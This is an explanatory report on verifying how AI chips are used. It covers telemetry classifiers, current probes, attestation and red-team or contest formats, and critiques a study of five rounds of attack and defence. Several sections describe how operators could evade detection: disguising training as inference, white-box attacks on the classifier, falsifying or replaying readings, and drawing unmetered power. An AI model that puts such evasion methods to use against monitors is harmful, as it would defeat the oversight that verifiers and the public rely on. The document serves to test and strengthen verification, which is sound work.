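# Red teams, testbeds and contests for AI compute verification

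## What compute verification claims and how an adversarial test checks it

Compute verification means checking how an organisation uses its AI chips when it may have a reason to hide some of that use. "Compute" means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. The operator runs the chips and is usually a company or a state. The verifier checks how the operator uses them and could be a regulator, a rival government or an international body. In most proposals, the operator first makes a confidential declaration of the work its hardware does, and the verifier then tests whether the declaration is accurate and complete. In an adversarial test of such a scheme, someone plays a cheating operator to see whether the check catches them.

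### Why hardware is the point of control

A developer of a large AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and can cross a border unseen, while chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute practical to govern. It is detectable, since large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, since a supplier can keep a chip from a buyer. It is quantifiable, and a few companies dominate several key steps of its supply chain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that high-end data centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for these chips could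 leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

US Executive Order 14110 provides some legal precedent. It required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers), according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026) in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. The order took effect in October 2023, and the government rescinded it in January 2025. A domestic reporting rule can rely on company records and the threat of penalties. An agreement between rival states to cap or halt large training runs has much less to rely on, and most of the verification literature addresses that harder case.

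Sastry and colleagues, who advocate the approach, acknowledge that it is limited because better algorithms and chips keep lowering the cost of a given capability, some dangerous narrow models need little compute, and controls create an incentive to evade them. They also write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is fair for counting chips, but much less so for verifying what the chips are doing when their owner is uncooperative, which is why the checks need testing.

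### The claims

A verifier may need to check where the chips are, whether they train models or only run them, which model they have loaded, and how much computation they have done. Which check matters most depends on the rule. An export control requires checking the chips' location. A ban on large training runs that still lets companies serve existing models to customers requires distinguishing training from use. A rule that a model must pass safety tests before release requires checking which model is deployed, because otherwise the developer could submit one model for testing and release another. A reporting threshold requires measuring the amount of computation.

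In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out four claims that a verifier must establish: declared work happened as described, that work complies with the rules, known data centres do no large undeclared work, and no large hidden clusters exist. If all four hold, the operator cannot have used large-scale compute in breach of the agreement. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips over several months. The scheme does not cover smaller violations, partly because measurement error would hide them.

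An operator who wants to cheat needs only one gap and will choose the statement where the risk of discovery is lowest. Suppose a verifier would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters. A rational cheat would build a hidden cluster, so the regime as a whole would have about a 30% chance of detecting cheating. Baker and colleagues note that an operator might instead spread small violations over several gaps, and that a hidden cluster may cost more than other ways to cheat. Still, a good result for one check is weak evidence that a regime works until someone has tested the others.

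### Training and inference

A neural network is a long series of calculations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In a forward pass, the network computes an output from an input. Running a finished model, called inference, consists of forward passes and does not change the weights.

Training adds two steps. After the forward pass on a batch of data, a loss function scores how far the output is from the desired one. The backward pass then works back through the network and computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Finally an update rule changes the weights a little, and the cycle starts again on the next batch. In symbols, close to those of Baker and colleagues:

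gᵢ = ∇L(f(Xᵢ; Wᵢ))  
Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the batch of data at step i, Wᵢ the weights, f the network, L the loss, gᵢ the gradient with respect to the weights, and u the update rule, which may use earlier gradients as well as the current one.

These steps leave physical traces. Rahman and Tajdari estimate that a backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as a forward pass, so a training step takes about three times the arithmetic of inference on the same batch, and correspondingly more energy. Training spread over many chips also requires them to exchange gradients, which are far larger than the text a model sends to its users. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using this difference by grouping chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and an external link wide enough for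 text but too narrow for gradients.

A busy chip can run near its limit during both training and inference, so a training step with three times the arithmetic takes longer but doesn't necessarily draw three times the power. A detector therefore has to use patterns over time, or several readings together. Training and inference are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. In some kinds of training, the model generates its own practice data as it goes, so a single training run contains long stretches of inference.

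### The families of checks

Baker and colleagues sort the more robust checks into six layers, each a set of similar mechanisms that could verify all four statements without the other layers. One layer consists of security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one network taps and the other analog sensors. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. The checks that matter most for adversarial testing fall into five families, which do not exactly match the layers.

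*Telemetry* means readings that a chip reports about itself, such as power, temperature and utilisation. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips, supply them through a standard software library. Rahman and Tajdari sample nine of these readings once a second and feed them to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort work into types. Collecting the readings does not measurably slow the chip and reveals no code, data or weights. A detailed profiling tool that another group used for a related task added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. Rahman and Tajdari present their work as evidence for built-in monitoring. But Baker and colleagues list high-level classification of workloads among their supplementary mechanisms, because even correctly identifying a workload as training does not show what kind of model the operator is training. Scher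 and Thiergart had already warned that many methods of this type look easy to spoof for a state willing to accept, for example, 20% slower training.

*External sensors* are measuring devices that the verifier owns and places outside the chip, such as a current probe on a cable or a power meter on a server's supply. They need no cooperation from the chip. Their main use in the RAND scheme is compute accounting, in which the verifier compares the total work the chips could have done with the work the operator has declared. In the simplest version the verifier counts the hours during which chips were active and divides the declared operations by the number an efficient chip would complete in an hour:

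chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that useful work achieves, is the weak point, because Baker and colleagues report values from below 1% to around 90%. If the verifier assumes 40% and the operator privately reaches 50%, the declared work takes only four fifths of the hours the verifier allots to it, leaving a fifth free for undeclared work. An honest operator that manages only 40% when the verifier assumes 50% cannot explain a fifth of its hours. Closer analysis of power readings may narrow the error, but the relation between power and operations is also complicated.

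*Attestation* is a signed statement from hardware about the software or model it is running. The chip measures what it has loaded and signs the result with a private cryptographic key. The verifier then uses the matching public key to confirm that the statement came from that chip. A related feature, secure boot, lets the chip start only with approved system software. Attestation could in principle answer all the questions about use, including which model produced which output. But it also requires the most trust in a device that the operator controls and that a possibly unfriendly company designed. Baker and colleagues point out that individual researchers on low budgets have broken the hardware security of leading firms. Software updates cannot fix some hardware flaws, and the group estimates that replacing even four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

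*Recomputation* means rerunning a sample of declared work on trusted machines and comparing the outputs. For training, the operator saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intervals. The verifier picks a checkpoint at random, reruns the training from there to the next one, and checks that the weights agree within the small variation that hardware introduces. Agreement shows that the declared procedure leads to the declared result. The verifier must also rule out that the operator fabricated the record without doing the work, and researchers have proposed further tests for this, such as a verifiably random starting point and order of data. Recomputation cannot reveal work that the operator left out of its declaration. Network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, could help by exposing unexplained traffic. However, the data volumes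 are hard to handle (a one-terabyte disk would fill in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds), and nobody has yet found a way to prove from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

*Inspection* is the least technical family. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips, compare serial numbers and install seals and cameras. Scher and Thiergart estimate that much of this could be ready in under a year, and they argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. Inspectors are much less effective at finding undisclosed sites. To find those, Baker and colleagues rely more on tracking chips from the factory through each change of owner, and on employees who know about the sites and might reveal them.

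### Disguised work and falsified readings

An operator can defeat a check by disguising the work or by falsifying the evidence. Disguise means changing a training run to make it look like permitted work. The instruments give accurate readings, but the verifier draws the wrong conclusion from them. O'Gara and colleagues mention two general classes of disguise, adding irrelevant computation and splitting a run across several data centres or providers. Falsification leaves the training run unchanged and corrupts the evidence, for instance through a tampered meter or a forged signature.

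Disguising a run usually slows every chip for as long as the run lasts, so a detector may be worth having even if a determined operator can evade it, provided the slowdown is large enough. Falsification may not slow the chips at all once it works, but it takes engineering skill and often physical access, and it can leave marks that an inspector could find.

The ways an adversary can evade verification depend on what it controls. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, who rents chips and controls only the software running on them, from a hardware operator, who controls the entire software stack. The tenant mostly has to disguise its workload. The operator could also switch off the telemetry or send the verifier false readings. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results depend on hardware that prevents both, so their detection rates apply only when the readings are genuine. An external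 sensor removes the need to trust the chip's readings, but an operator might still bring in electricity through an unmetered cable or generator. A test that lets attackers alter only the workload does not cover disabled telemetry, false readings or unmetered power.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Covert training is training a model on hardware that the operator has declared idle or in use for other work. A check's detection rate is the share of covert training it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work it flags. Most classifiers produce a score and flag work that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider, which has paying customers to keep.

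Accuracy combines the two rates into one number, which depends on the share of innocent chip-hours in the test data. If 99% of chip-hours are innocent, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

Even a small false-alarm rate can produce many false flags at scale. For example, in a data centre with 10,000 chips, all doing permitted work, a check that judges each chip once an hour with a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false flags an hour, or 2,400 a day. If 100 of the chips were instead training covertly and the check had a detection rate of 90%, each hour would bring about 90 correct flags and 99 false ones, so a flag would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The verifier can respond to a flag by asking for an explanation, investigating, or demanding more intrusive access, but it cannot do this 2,400 times a day.

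Waiting for repeated flags is a limited remedy for false alarms because the classifier's errors are probably not independent from hour to hour. If they were, a chip running permitted work would draw three flags in a row only once in a million sequences. But a permitted program that resembles training will keep resembling it, so the same few customers will attract most of the false flags. Misses are also likely to repeat. A training run lasts for months and gives the verifier thousands of chances to detect it, but a disguise that fools the classifier in one hour will probably fool it in the next.

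### What failed attacks can prove

A detection rate depends on which attacks the testers chose. The easiest test uses the same kinds of disguise as the detector's training data, and it mainly shows that the detector has learned that data. A better test uses a kind of disguise that the builders left out of training. Rahman and Tajdari group their attacks into 20 families, train the classifier on 19, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each family. This measures how well the detector handles a limited kind of novelty, because the same people thought of all 20 families. Any technique they didn't think of is missing from both the training data and the test.

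A white-box test goes further by letting the attacker know how the detector works inside and look for its blind spots. An adaptive attacker changes approach in response to the detector. White-box access and adaptation often occur together, but either can occur alone. Someone who knows nothing about the internals can still adapt if they learn after each attempt whether the alarm went off, and someone with the complete source code may try one attack and stop. In a real verification regime, how much an attacker knows is partly a policy choice. Baker and colleagues observe that publishing a method lets outsiders test it and rivals trust it, but also helps a cheat prepare. They suggest that it may be best to publish some details and keep others confidential.

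As a second example, suppose testers make 20 attempts to hide a training run and the check catches all of them. If the attempts were a random sample of the attacks an adversary might use, and each succeeded with probability p, the chance that all 20 would fail is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.14. The result is therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to about 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 failed attempts in a row.

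Even the 14% figure understates the risk, because it describes the average attack and a real adversary would use the best one. If one possible disguise in a hundred always works and the rest never do, a random sample of 20 has about an 82% chance of missing every disguise that works, which would give the detector a perfect score. An operator with identical chips and a copy of the detector could search until it found a working disguise, then use only that one and succeed 100% of the time. Testers also try the attacks they happen to think of rather than a random sample, and 20 variations on one idea provide little more information than a single attempt. A success is much easier to interpret than a run of failures, since one working attack establishes that a weakness exists.

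### Four formats of test

In the most common format for research papers, the researchers who build the detector also write the attacks. They train a classifier, devise ways to beat it, retrain it on those attacks and repeat. Rahman and Tajdari did five such rounds. This format takes few resources, and the attackers know the detector's internals better than anyone. But the attacks and the defence draw on the same ideas, and the researchers decide when to stop, often after a round in which the defence has caught up with the attacks.

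An independent red team is a group that tries to defeat the verification system and had no part in building it. Such a team works best on a testbed, a standing installation of hardware and checks where it can try attacks repeatedly. With the right permissions, the team can attack cables, firmware and log files as well as the workload, and so test whether the system detects falsified readings as well as disguised work. How much a failed attack shows depends on the team's skill, time and access, so a report that omits these is hard to use. Independent testing is also uncommon, and hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to stress-test their products.

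An open contest invites anyone to attack the check, normally for a prize. It can reach people the organisers would not have thought to hire, and it weakens the objection that the attacks all came from one group. A contest that nobody wins is hard to interpret, because the check may be sound or the prize may have been too small to interest anyone capable of breaking it. Ordinary bounties for even the most serious hardware vulnerabilities rarely exceed $100,000, according to Baker and colleagues, which is little compared with what a covert training run is worth to a state. They propose an international competition run by the US standards institute NIST, or attacks by intelligence agencies, after the first pilot programmes and before anyone manufactures verification equipment in quantity.

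In a staged exercise, one team plays the host of a site, who may be concealing a violation, and another plays the inspectors. The format comes from arms control and tests people and procedures as much as instruments. It shows whether inspectors ask to see the right room, how they handle an ambiguous reading, and what they do when the host refuses access on grounds of secrecy. An exercise can reveal that a procedure fails even when every sensor works, but the results do not yield a statistical detection rate, because a team can run only a few exercises and the organisers usually limit the cheating in advance.

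## Five rounds of attack and defence on chip telemetry

In June 2026, Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Tajdari of the University of Virginia published a study of whether detection or evasion prevails when each side responds to the other. In each of five rounds, they disguised AI training to try to evade a classifier based on chip telemetry, then retrained the classifier. Earlier researchers had shown that such a classifier can separate AI work from other computing when nobody is hiding anything. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that defenders are "structurally favored", but their data support a narrower claim.

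### The data and the classifier

The study covers 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models from four hardware generations, ranging from a laptop card to the B200, a data centre chip. Each run used one to eight chips in a single machine. The chips trained a model in 867 runs, 421 of which were disguised, and ran inference in 352. In the remaining 185, they did other work, such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, or sat idle.

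These run counts add up, but Rahman and Tajdari give inconsistent counts of distinct workloads. They state a total of 162, while their two breakdowns by category add up to 152 and 149. The breakdowns differ because one lists 19 kinds of non-AI work and the other 16. The discrepancy does not change any detection rate, but it leaves some doubt about how varied the innocent work was, and the false-alarm rate depends on that variety.

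The nine readings, taken once a second, are processor activity, memory activity, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari cut each record into overlapping windows, 30 seconds long for the main results, and compute 166 summary numbers for each window. Most are simple statistics such as averages and spreads, while others measure repeating patterns, such as how closely the power draw resembles itself a few seconds earlier.

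A random forest then classifies the windows. It combines the answers of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the summary numbers, into a probability that a window shows training. The forest reached 98.2% accuracy, while a simpler method that only adds up the weighted summary numbers reached 89.8% on the same data, so much of the information lies in combinations of those numbers.

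Rhythm matters because the overall level of activity is a poor guide to whether a chip is training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 chip and measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. The version of the classifier they propose for actual use therefore has two stages. The first forest uses every feature to determine whether the work is AI. If it is, a second forest classifies it as training or inference without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, so an operator gains nothing by copying the levels of a typical inference chip.

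The classifier also works well on GPU models it wasn't trained on, provided its training data covers a variety of chips. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4% whichever model they left out. A classifier trained on only one consumer card often scored below 50% on data centre chips.

### The five rounds

In each round the attackers looked for weaknesses in the current classifier and wrote disguises to exploit them. The defenders then added the disguised runs to the classifier's data, labelled as training workloads, and refitted it. In some rounds they also gave it new features. After Round 3, for instance, they added measures of cumulative energy and of how power and memory use vary together.

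The table gives the detection rates that Rahman and Tajdari report. Ranges run from the most to the least successful disguise in each round. The baseline classifier was trained only on undisguised workloads and scored 97.6% on undisguised workloads held out from training.

| Round | Class of disguise | Baseline classifier | Previous round's classifier | Retrained, seen disguise | Retrained, unseen disguise |
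|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reduced or uneven use of the chip | 6–96% | (the baseline) | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Smaller memory use, imitation of non-AI work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training mixed with inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combinations of earlier classes | 19–100% | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Disguised training spread over chips | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
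| 5 | White-box attacks | not measured | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

In Round 5 the attackers had white-box access to the Round 4 classifier, so they could inspect its internals. They looked for patterns of work that it would misclassify, and in some attacks they ran a copy of it alongside their own training to see when it was about to flag them. The best of these attacks evaded the Round 4 classifier 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught every white-box disguise it had examples of, but it caught unseen ones only 43% to 87% of the time.

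The figures for unseen disguises come from training the classifier on all but one family and testing it on the family left out. A classifier that had only memorised the look of each disguise would miss that family, so one that catches it must rely on something that different kinds of disguised training have in common. Detection averaged 92.2% across all 20 families, or 95.2% without the two white-box families, and was above 90% for 15 families. The lowest rate was 42.6%, for a white-box disguise that updates only a small part of the model and mixes those updates into a large amount of inference. The next lowest was 59.1%, for a much simpler disguise from Round 1 that keeps the chip lightly loaded and requires no knowledge of the classifier.

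Even this test overstates how new the left-out disguises were to the classifier. Some families are similar, so leaving one out still leaves similar examples in the training data. Both white-box families, for example, mix training with other work. The defenders also chose features with the disguises in mind. They added measures of how memory fills up at the start of a run because one disguise had fooled an earlier classifier on that point. Those features still reflect what the defenders learned from that disguise, even when its runs are removed from the training data.

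The column for the previous round's classifier shows the results of a harder test, because the defenders had finished that classifier before the attackers wrote the new disguises. Its worst results were 20% in Round 2, 48% in Round 3, 71% against several chips in Round 4 and 6% in Round 5. In Round 3, the classifier that had already been through two rounds did slightly worse than the baseline, which had never encountered a disguise, so practice against one class of disguise had not helped it against the next. These figures understate average performance, because the attackers designed their disguises around the weaknesses of the classifier they faced. But a real operator would also target the detector's weaknesses, and would do so after the verifier had installed it.

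### What the 98.2% covers

The headline accuracy of 98.2% comes from five-fold cross-validation. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every group. The tests covered 26,496 windows from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs. The other eight runs were too short to yield five readings.

They describe the 98.2% figure as a "non-adversarial, pre-hardening baseline", which cannot be right, because only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised and at least 413 of the runs behind the figure were therefore disguised training. Cross-validation also kept all windows from one run in the same group but, as far as the description shows, did not group runs that used the same disguise. If so, the classifier had usually trained on other examples of the disguise it was tested on. The 98.2% is therefore an average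 over undisguised work and mostly familiar disguises. The corresponding figure for unfamiliar disguises is 92.2%.

Later papers sometimes confuse these figures. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites 98.2% as the mean accuracy across twenty families when each is left out in turn, which is six points too high. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) says that accuracy falls from 98.2% to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. This matches the abstract of Rahman and Tajdari's study, but neither the paper nor the abstract mentions that the 43–87% range is for unseen white-box disguises. Rahman and Tajdari's own wording is easy to misread, because they mention 98.2% alongside "leave-one-out adversarial robustness" when discussing what the hardware must provide.

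In the headline test, the classifier had a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, and 97.4% of its flags were correct. Together, these rates imply that training made up a little over half of the test data. At a site where covert training took up just 1% of chip time, only about one in four of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

It is also unclear how the 3.06% fits with Rahman and Tajdari's statement that a classifier trained on data from all nine GPU models is 100% accurate on new, undisguised workloads. All the permitted work in the study was undisguised, so a classifier with that accuracy would raise no false alarms. Perhaps the 100% figure is for a classifier trained without disguised examples, and retraining it to recognise training hidden among inference caused the false alarms by making it more likely to mistake real inference for training. The published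 results don't show whether this is right, because they give detection rates for each round without the matching false-alarm rates.

The permitted work in the study was also easier than what a verifier would meet. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference that serves many users at once, the main permitted workload in a data centre that sells access to AI models. Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate for that workload, which could be higher or lower than 3%.

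### Are defenders favoured?

The multi-chip results are the strongest evidence for the paper's claim. The classifier caught each of the four families of multi-chip disguise at least 99.6% of the time, even when it had not trained on that family. Large models need many chips, so an operator could not avoid this setting. Chips that train a model together must also keep exchanging data, which is one more pattern to hide. Rahman and Tajdari write that their classifier learned to recognise this traffic on the fast links between chips. But none of the nine readings measures those links, so the classifier could only have detected the traffic through its effect on readings such as power and utilisation.

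How far the result extends is uncertain. The largest test used eight chips in one machine, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters, whereas the agreements under discussion concern thousands of chips in many machines. The four disguises were also multi-chip versions of techniques that the classifier had already been exposed to on one chip. Most importantly, Rahman and Tajdari report no white-box attack on the multi-chip classifier, so their best detection rates were not measured against their most capable attacker.

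Rahman and Tajdari treat white-box access as a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. That may fit a domestic regulator that can keep its methods secret. In an agreement between rival states, each side would have good reason to insist on inspecting a detector before accepting it for use on its data centres, and that inspection would give attackers the same access. Rahman and Tajdari have also released their classifier and invited others to break it, so a verifier that used the published version would normally face white-box attacks.

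The claim of a structural advantage also depends on who moves last. Each round ended with the defenders retraining, after which every known disguise failed. If the study had stopped halfway through Round 5, its last result would have been an attack with a 94% success rate. Rahman and Tajdari call for more white-box rounds to find out whether resistance keeps improving or whether an attacker with inside knowledge can always win. That is very close to the question their claim is meant to answer.

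A verifier needs examples of a new disguise before it can retrain its classifier. In the study, the defenders always had correctly labelled examples because they had written the attacks themselves. A real operator would not hand over its disguised runs, so the verifier would have to find them through, for example, a whistleblower or an inspection, or invent the same disguise independently. Until then, it would be relying on a classifier that had not been trained on the new disguise, much like the previous round's classifier in the study.

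Having the same team attack and defend also affected the attacks, although Rahman and Tajdari tried hard to defeat their own classifier. One of their Round 2 disguises reduced the baseline's detection rate to zero. But every attack worked within PyTorch, a standard software framework for building neural networks, and none used custom low-level code to change how the chip carries out individual calculations, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A state or a large AI company would have engineers who write such code routinely. The results are good evidence about competent attackers who use ordinary tools, but much weaker evidence about the adversaries an international agreement would be designed to address.

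Cost might still favour the defence. Rahman and Tajdari argue that hiding training by mixing it with other work, or padding it with idle time, is uneconomic at the scale of the largest models. An operator whose chips spend a tenth of their time on training needs about ten times as many chips to finish by the same date. But a large AI company always has inference to run for paying customers, and if that work fills the other nine tenths, the revenue pays for the extra chips.

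### The energy argument

The claim of structural advantage rests on an argument from physics. Training on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same text, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that it also takes about three times as much energy. An operator can change when this energy is used or train less, but it cannot remove the difference without removing the weight updates that the model needs to learn. Rahman and Tajdari speculate that energy will become more important as attackers learn to defeat other features.

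The comparison holds for a fixed amount of text, and a verifier does not usually know how much text the chips have processed. Let N be the amount handled in inference, M the amount used for training, and e the energy of one forward pass on one unit of text. Leaving aside overheads such as cooling, the total energy is

E = e(N + 3M)

The verifier can measure E, but energy alone cannot show whether the chips did any training. If e is 1 and E is 100, the chips may have served 100 units of inference and done no training, or served 70 units and trained on 10. The verifier needs an independent figure for N, perhaps from network taps or audited customer records, and the reliability of the argument depends on that source. Telemetry does not supply this figure because it reveals nothing about the content of the work, which is also why it is acceptable to customers who want to protect their data.

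The energy per operation also varies. In a second paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much extra computation an operator could hide if the verifier had a perfect power meter and knew that the declared work had really run. Both assumptions help the verifier, but the operator controls the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data sit in memory, and the chip's voltage, all of which affect the energy per operation. On an Nvidia A100, that energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, and it varied by a factor of two even with the number format fixed.

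An operator can exploit this spread by doing its declared work cheaply and spending the energy it saves on hidden work. The amount it can hide in this way is at most

hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + ΔE₀] ÷ r_hidden

where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything except computation, and r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. More declared work therefore gives more cover but less room, and the worst case for the verifier comes when declared work takes up about 42% of the chip's capacity.

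In that case the meter cannot rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in the period at the declared number format. The value can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. This upper bound assumes the most favourable conditions for the cheat, and real schedules may not reach it, but the three researchers constructed one that hid at least 0.41 on the same measure. The bound fell to 0.059 only when they gave the verifier more powers, including rerunning the declared work under the same operating conditions. The exact values may change, because the measurements come from a single type of chip whose clock speed the researchers could not fix, but they are large enough to show that energy by itself is a weak constraint.

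Rahman and Tajdari's classifier does not do this kind of energy accounting either. In its two-stage version, the forest that separates training from inference ignores absolute power and uses the shape and timing of the readings. Its detection rates are experimental findings about those patterns. Training's extra energy use may help explain the patterns, but it does not guarantee that they will persist when training is disguised in a new way.

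### Readings that the operator could falsify

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its tenants, but when the company itself is under suspicion, the readings pass through software it runs. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could report numbers it never measured, or replay a recording of permitted work while the chip does something else. Retraining a classifier does not defend against this, because the data it receives do describe permitted work.

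Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that the hardware would have to provide:

- *A protected path for reading the counters.* The monitoring program must get its values from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as a secure area of the chip's firmware. Otherwise anyone with sufficient control of the software can return false numbers.
- *A signed channel to the verifier.* The chip must sign its readings with a key built into the hardware, so that nobody can substitute another chip's data on the way. Each message must also include a fresh value that prevents the operator from passing off old readings as new.
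- *Verified monitoring software.* The hardware must confirm that the monitoring program and the classifier are the approved versions. An operator could otherwise install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

Kimpson and colleagues write in their paper on hidden computation that tamper-resistant reading paths and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist. The detection rates in the five rounds are therefore forecasts of how telemetry would perform on hardware that has not been built. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and describe their work as moving the difficulty from machine learning to hardware security. The three guarantees also protect a reading mainly after the chip has produced it, so an operator with physical access might interfere with the sensor or the electrical supply it measures.

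In one part of the study, Rahman and Tajdari compared the telemetry with an outside instrument, a commercial smart plug that recorded power at the wall during 49 runs on a desktop computer. On undisguised work, each additional watt reported by the GPU corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall, so the GPU's power reading was accurate when nobody had tampered with it. Several disguises made the computer's main processor work much harder. The GPU's telemetry did not capture this extra load, but the plug did, and the gap between wall power and reported GPU power rose from 68–80 watts in ordinary AI and scientific work to 180–230 watts. External sensors can therefore expose some disguises as well as avoid the problem of falsified readings, although such a gap would be harder to find in the power supply of a whole data centre.

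### Probing chips that nobody trusts

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that the operator may have altered both the GPU and the computer around it. Their verifier ignores everything the chip reports about itself. It sends the chip a task, checks the answer, and measures how long the answer took. A chip busy with other work should respond late.

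They tried four kinds of task. One is a puzzle that the chip can solve only by making many guesses in parallel. Another is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. A third multiplies large matrices, which occupies the same specialised circuits as a neural network. On an older T4 chip, the guessing puzzle took longer when a small language model was running at the same time, and longer still with a larger one. The matrix task showed a similar pattern on an H100.

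The fourth task tests what the chip's memory contains. The verifier fills most of the memory with random data, which the operator cannot compress, then sends questions at unpredictable times. The chip must read scattered pieces of the data to answer them. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100, the delay exceeded 350 milliseconds, which was easy to detect. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter language model on the same chip, the model displaced part of the random data and the answers came back late.

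This approach needs less trust than telemetry but interferes more with the chip's normal use. The three computing tasks have to run continuously, so they raise power consumption and noticeably slow legitimate work. The memory test has almost no effect on speed or power, but it works by occupying memory that the operator would otherwise use.

Rahman and Tajdari describe this research as a way to detect training, but the probes indicate only how busy a chip is or whether its memory still holds the verifier's data. The language models in the experiments were mostly or entirely doing inference. The memory test would therefore suit chips that the operator has declared idle, since a chip full of the verifier's random data has little space for a large model. On chips declared to be serving customers, a slow answer would show only that the chip was working, as declared.

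Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as rough indicators of use, and do not claim that these would withstand a determined adversary. They ran no rounds of attack and defence. They also set no formal thresholds and give no rates of missed detections or false alarms, so their results cannot be compared numerically with the five rounds. To stop an operator from passing the task to other hardware, they propose checking tiny rounding differences characteristic of each GPU model. This check cannot identify an individual chip, and Monfared and colleagues accept that an identical chip could answer instead. In a data centre with thousands of identical chips, the operator could keep a few free to answer for the rest, unless the verifier challenged all of them at once.

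## Two tests of an outside current probe on one GPU

A verifier that cannot trust a chip's own readings can instead measure the electricity going into it. The current a GPU draws changes from moment to moment with the work it is doing. If the verifier owns the meter, the operator cannot fool it by forging software counters or replaying an old log, and has to change the computation itself. Two studies from 2026 tried this on an Nvidia H200, a data centre GPU. Both used equipment at Amodo Design, which provides GPUs fitted with sensors for security research. Gargiulo and Kulp built a detector that recognises training, then tried to hide training from it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded permitted work and flagged whatever differed from it.

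### The probe and the access it requires

The probe in both studies is a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a cable. A changing current in the cable induces a voltage in the loop, so the coil needs no electrical contact and does not interrupt the supply. It responds to changes at frequencies from 34 hertz to 30 megahertz but not to a steady current, so its readings cannot give the total energy that Kimpson and colleagues needed for their limit on hidden computation. Both detectors use the current's rhythm and mix of frequencies, not its size.

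Apart from trust, the probe's advantage over telemetry is speed. Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine telemetry measurements once a second, while Gargiulo and Kulp sampled a single probe measurement about ten million times a second. Most of that speed was unnecessary, because nearly all the useful signal lies below 20 kilohertz. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%.

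An operator may object to a fast probe because the same signal can reveal private information. Other researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. Kulp supervises work on such leaks at MATS, a research training programme. The MATS page on that work, *Gabriel Kulp*, lists prompts, responses and model weights as targets, and power fluctuations as one possible source. A slower probe might reveal less, but neither study measured how much private information remains at the lower rate.

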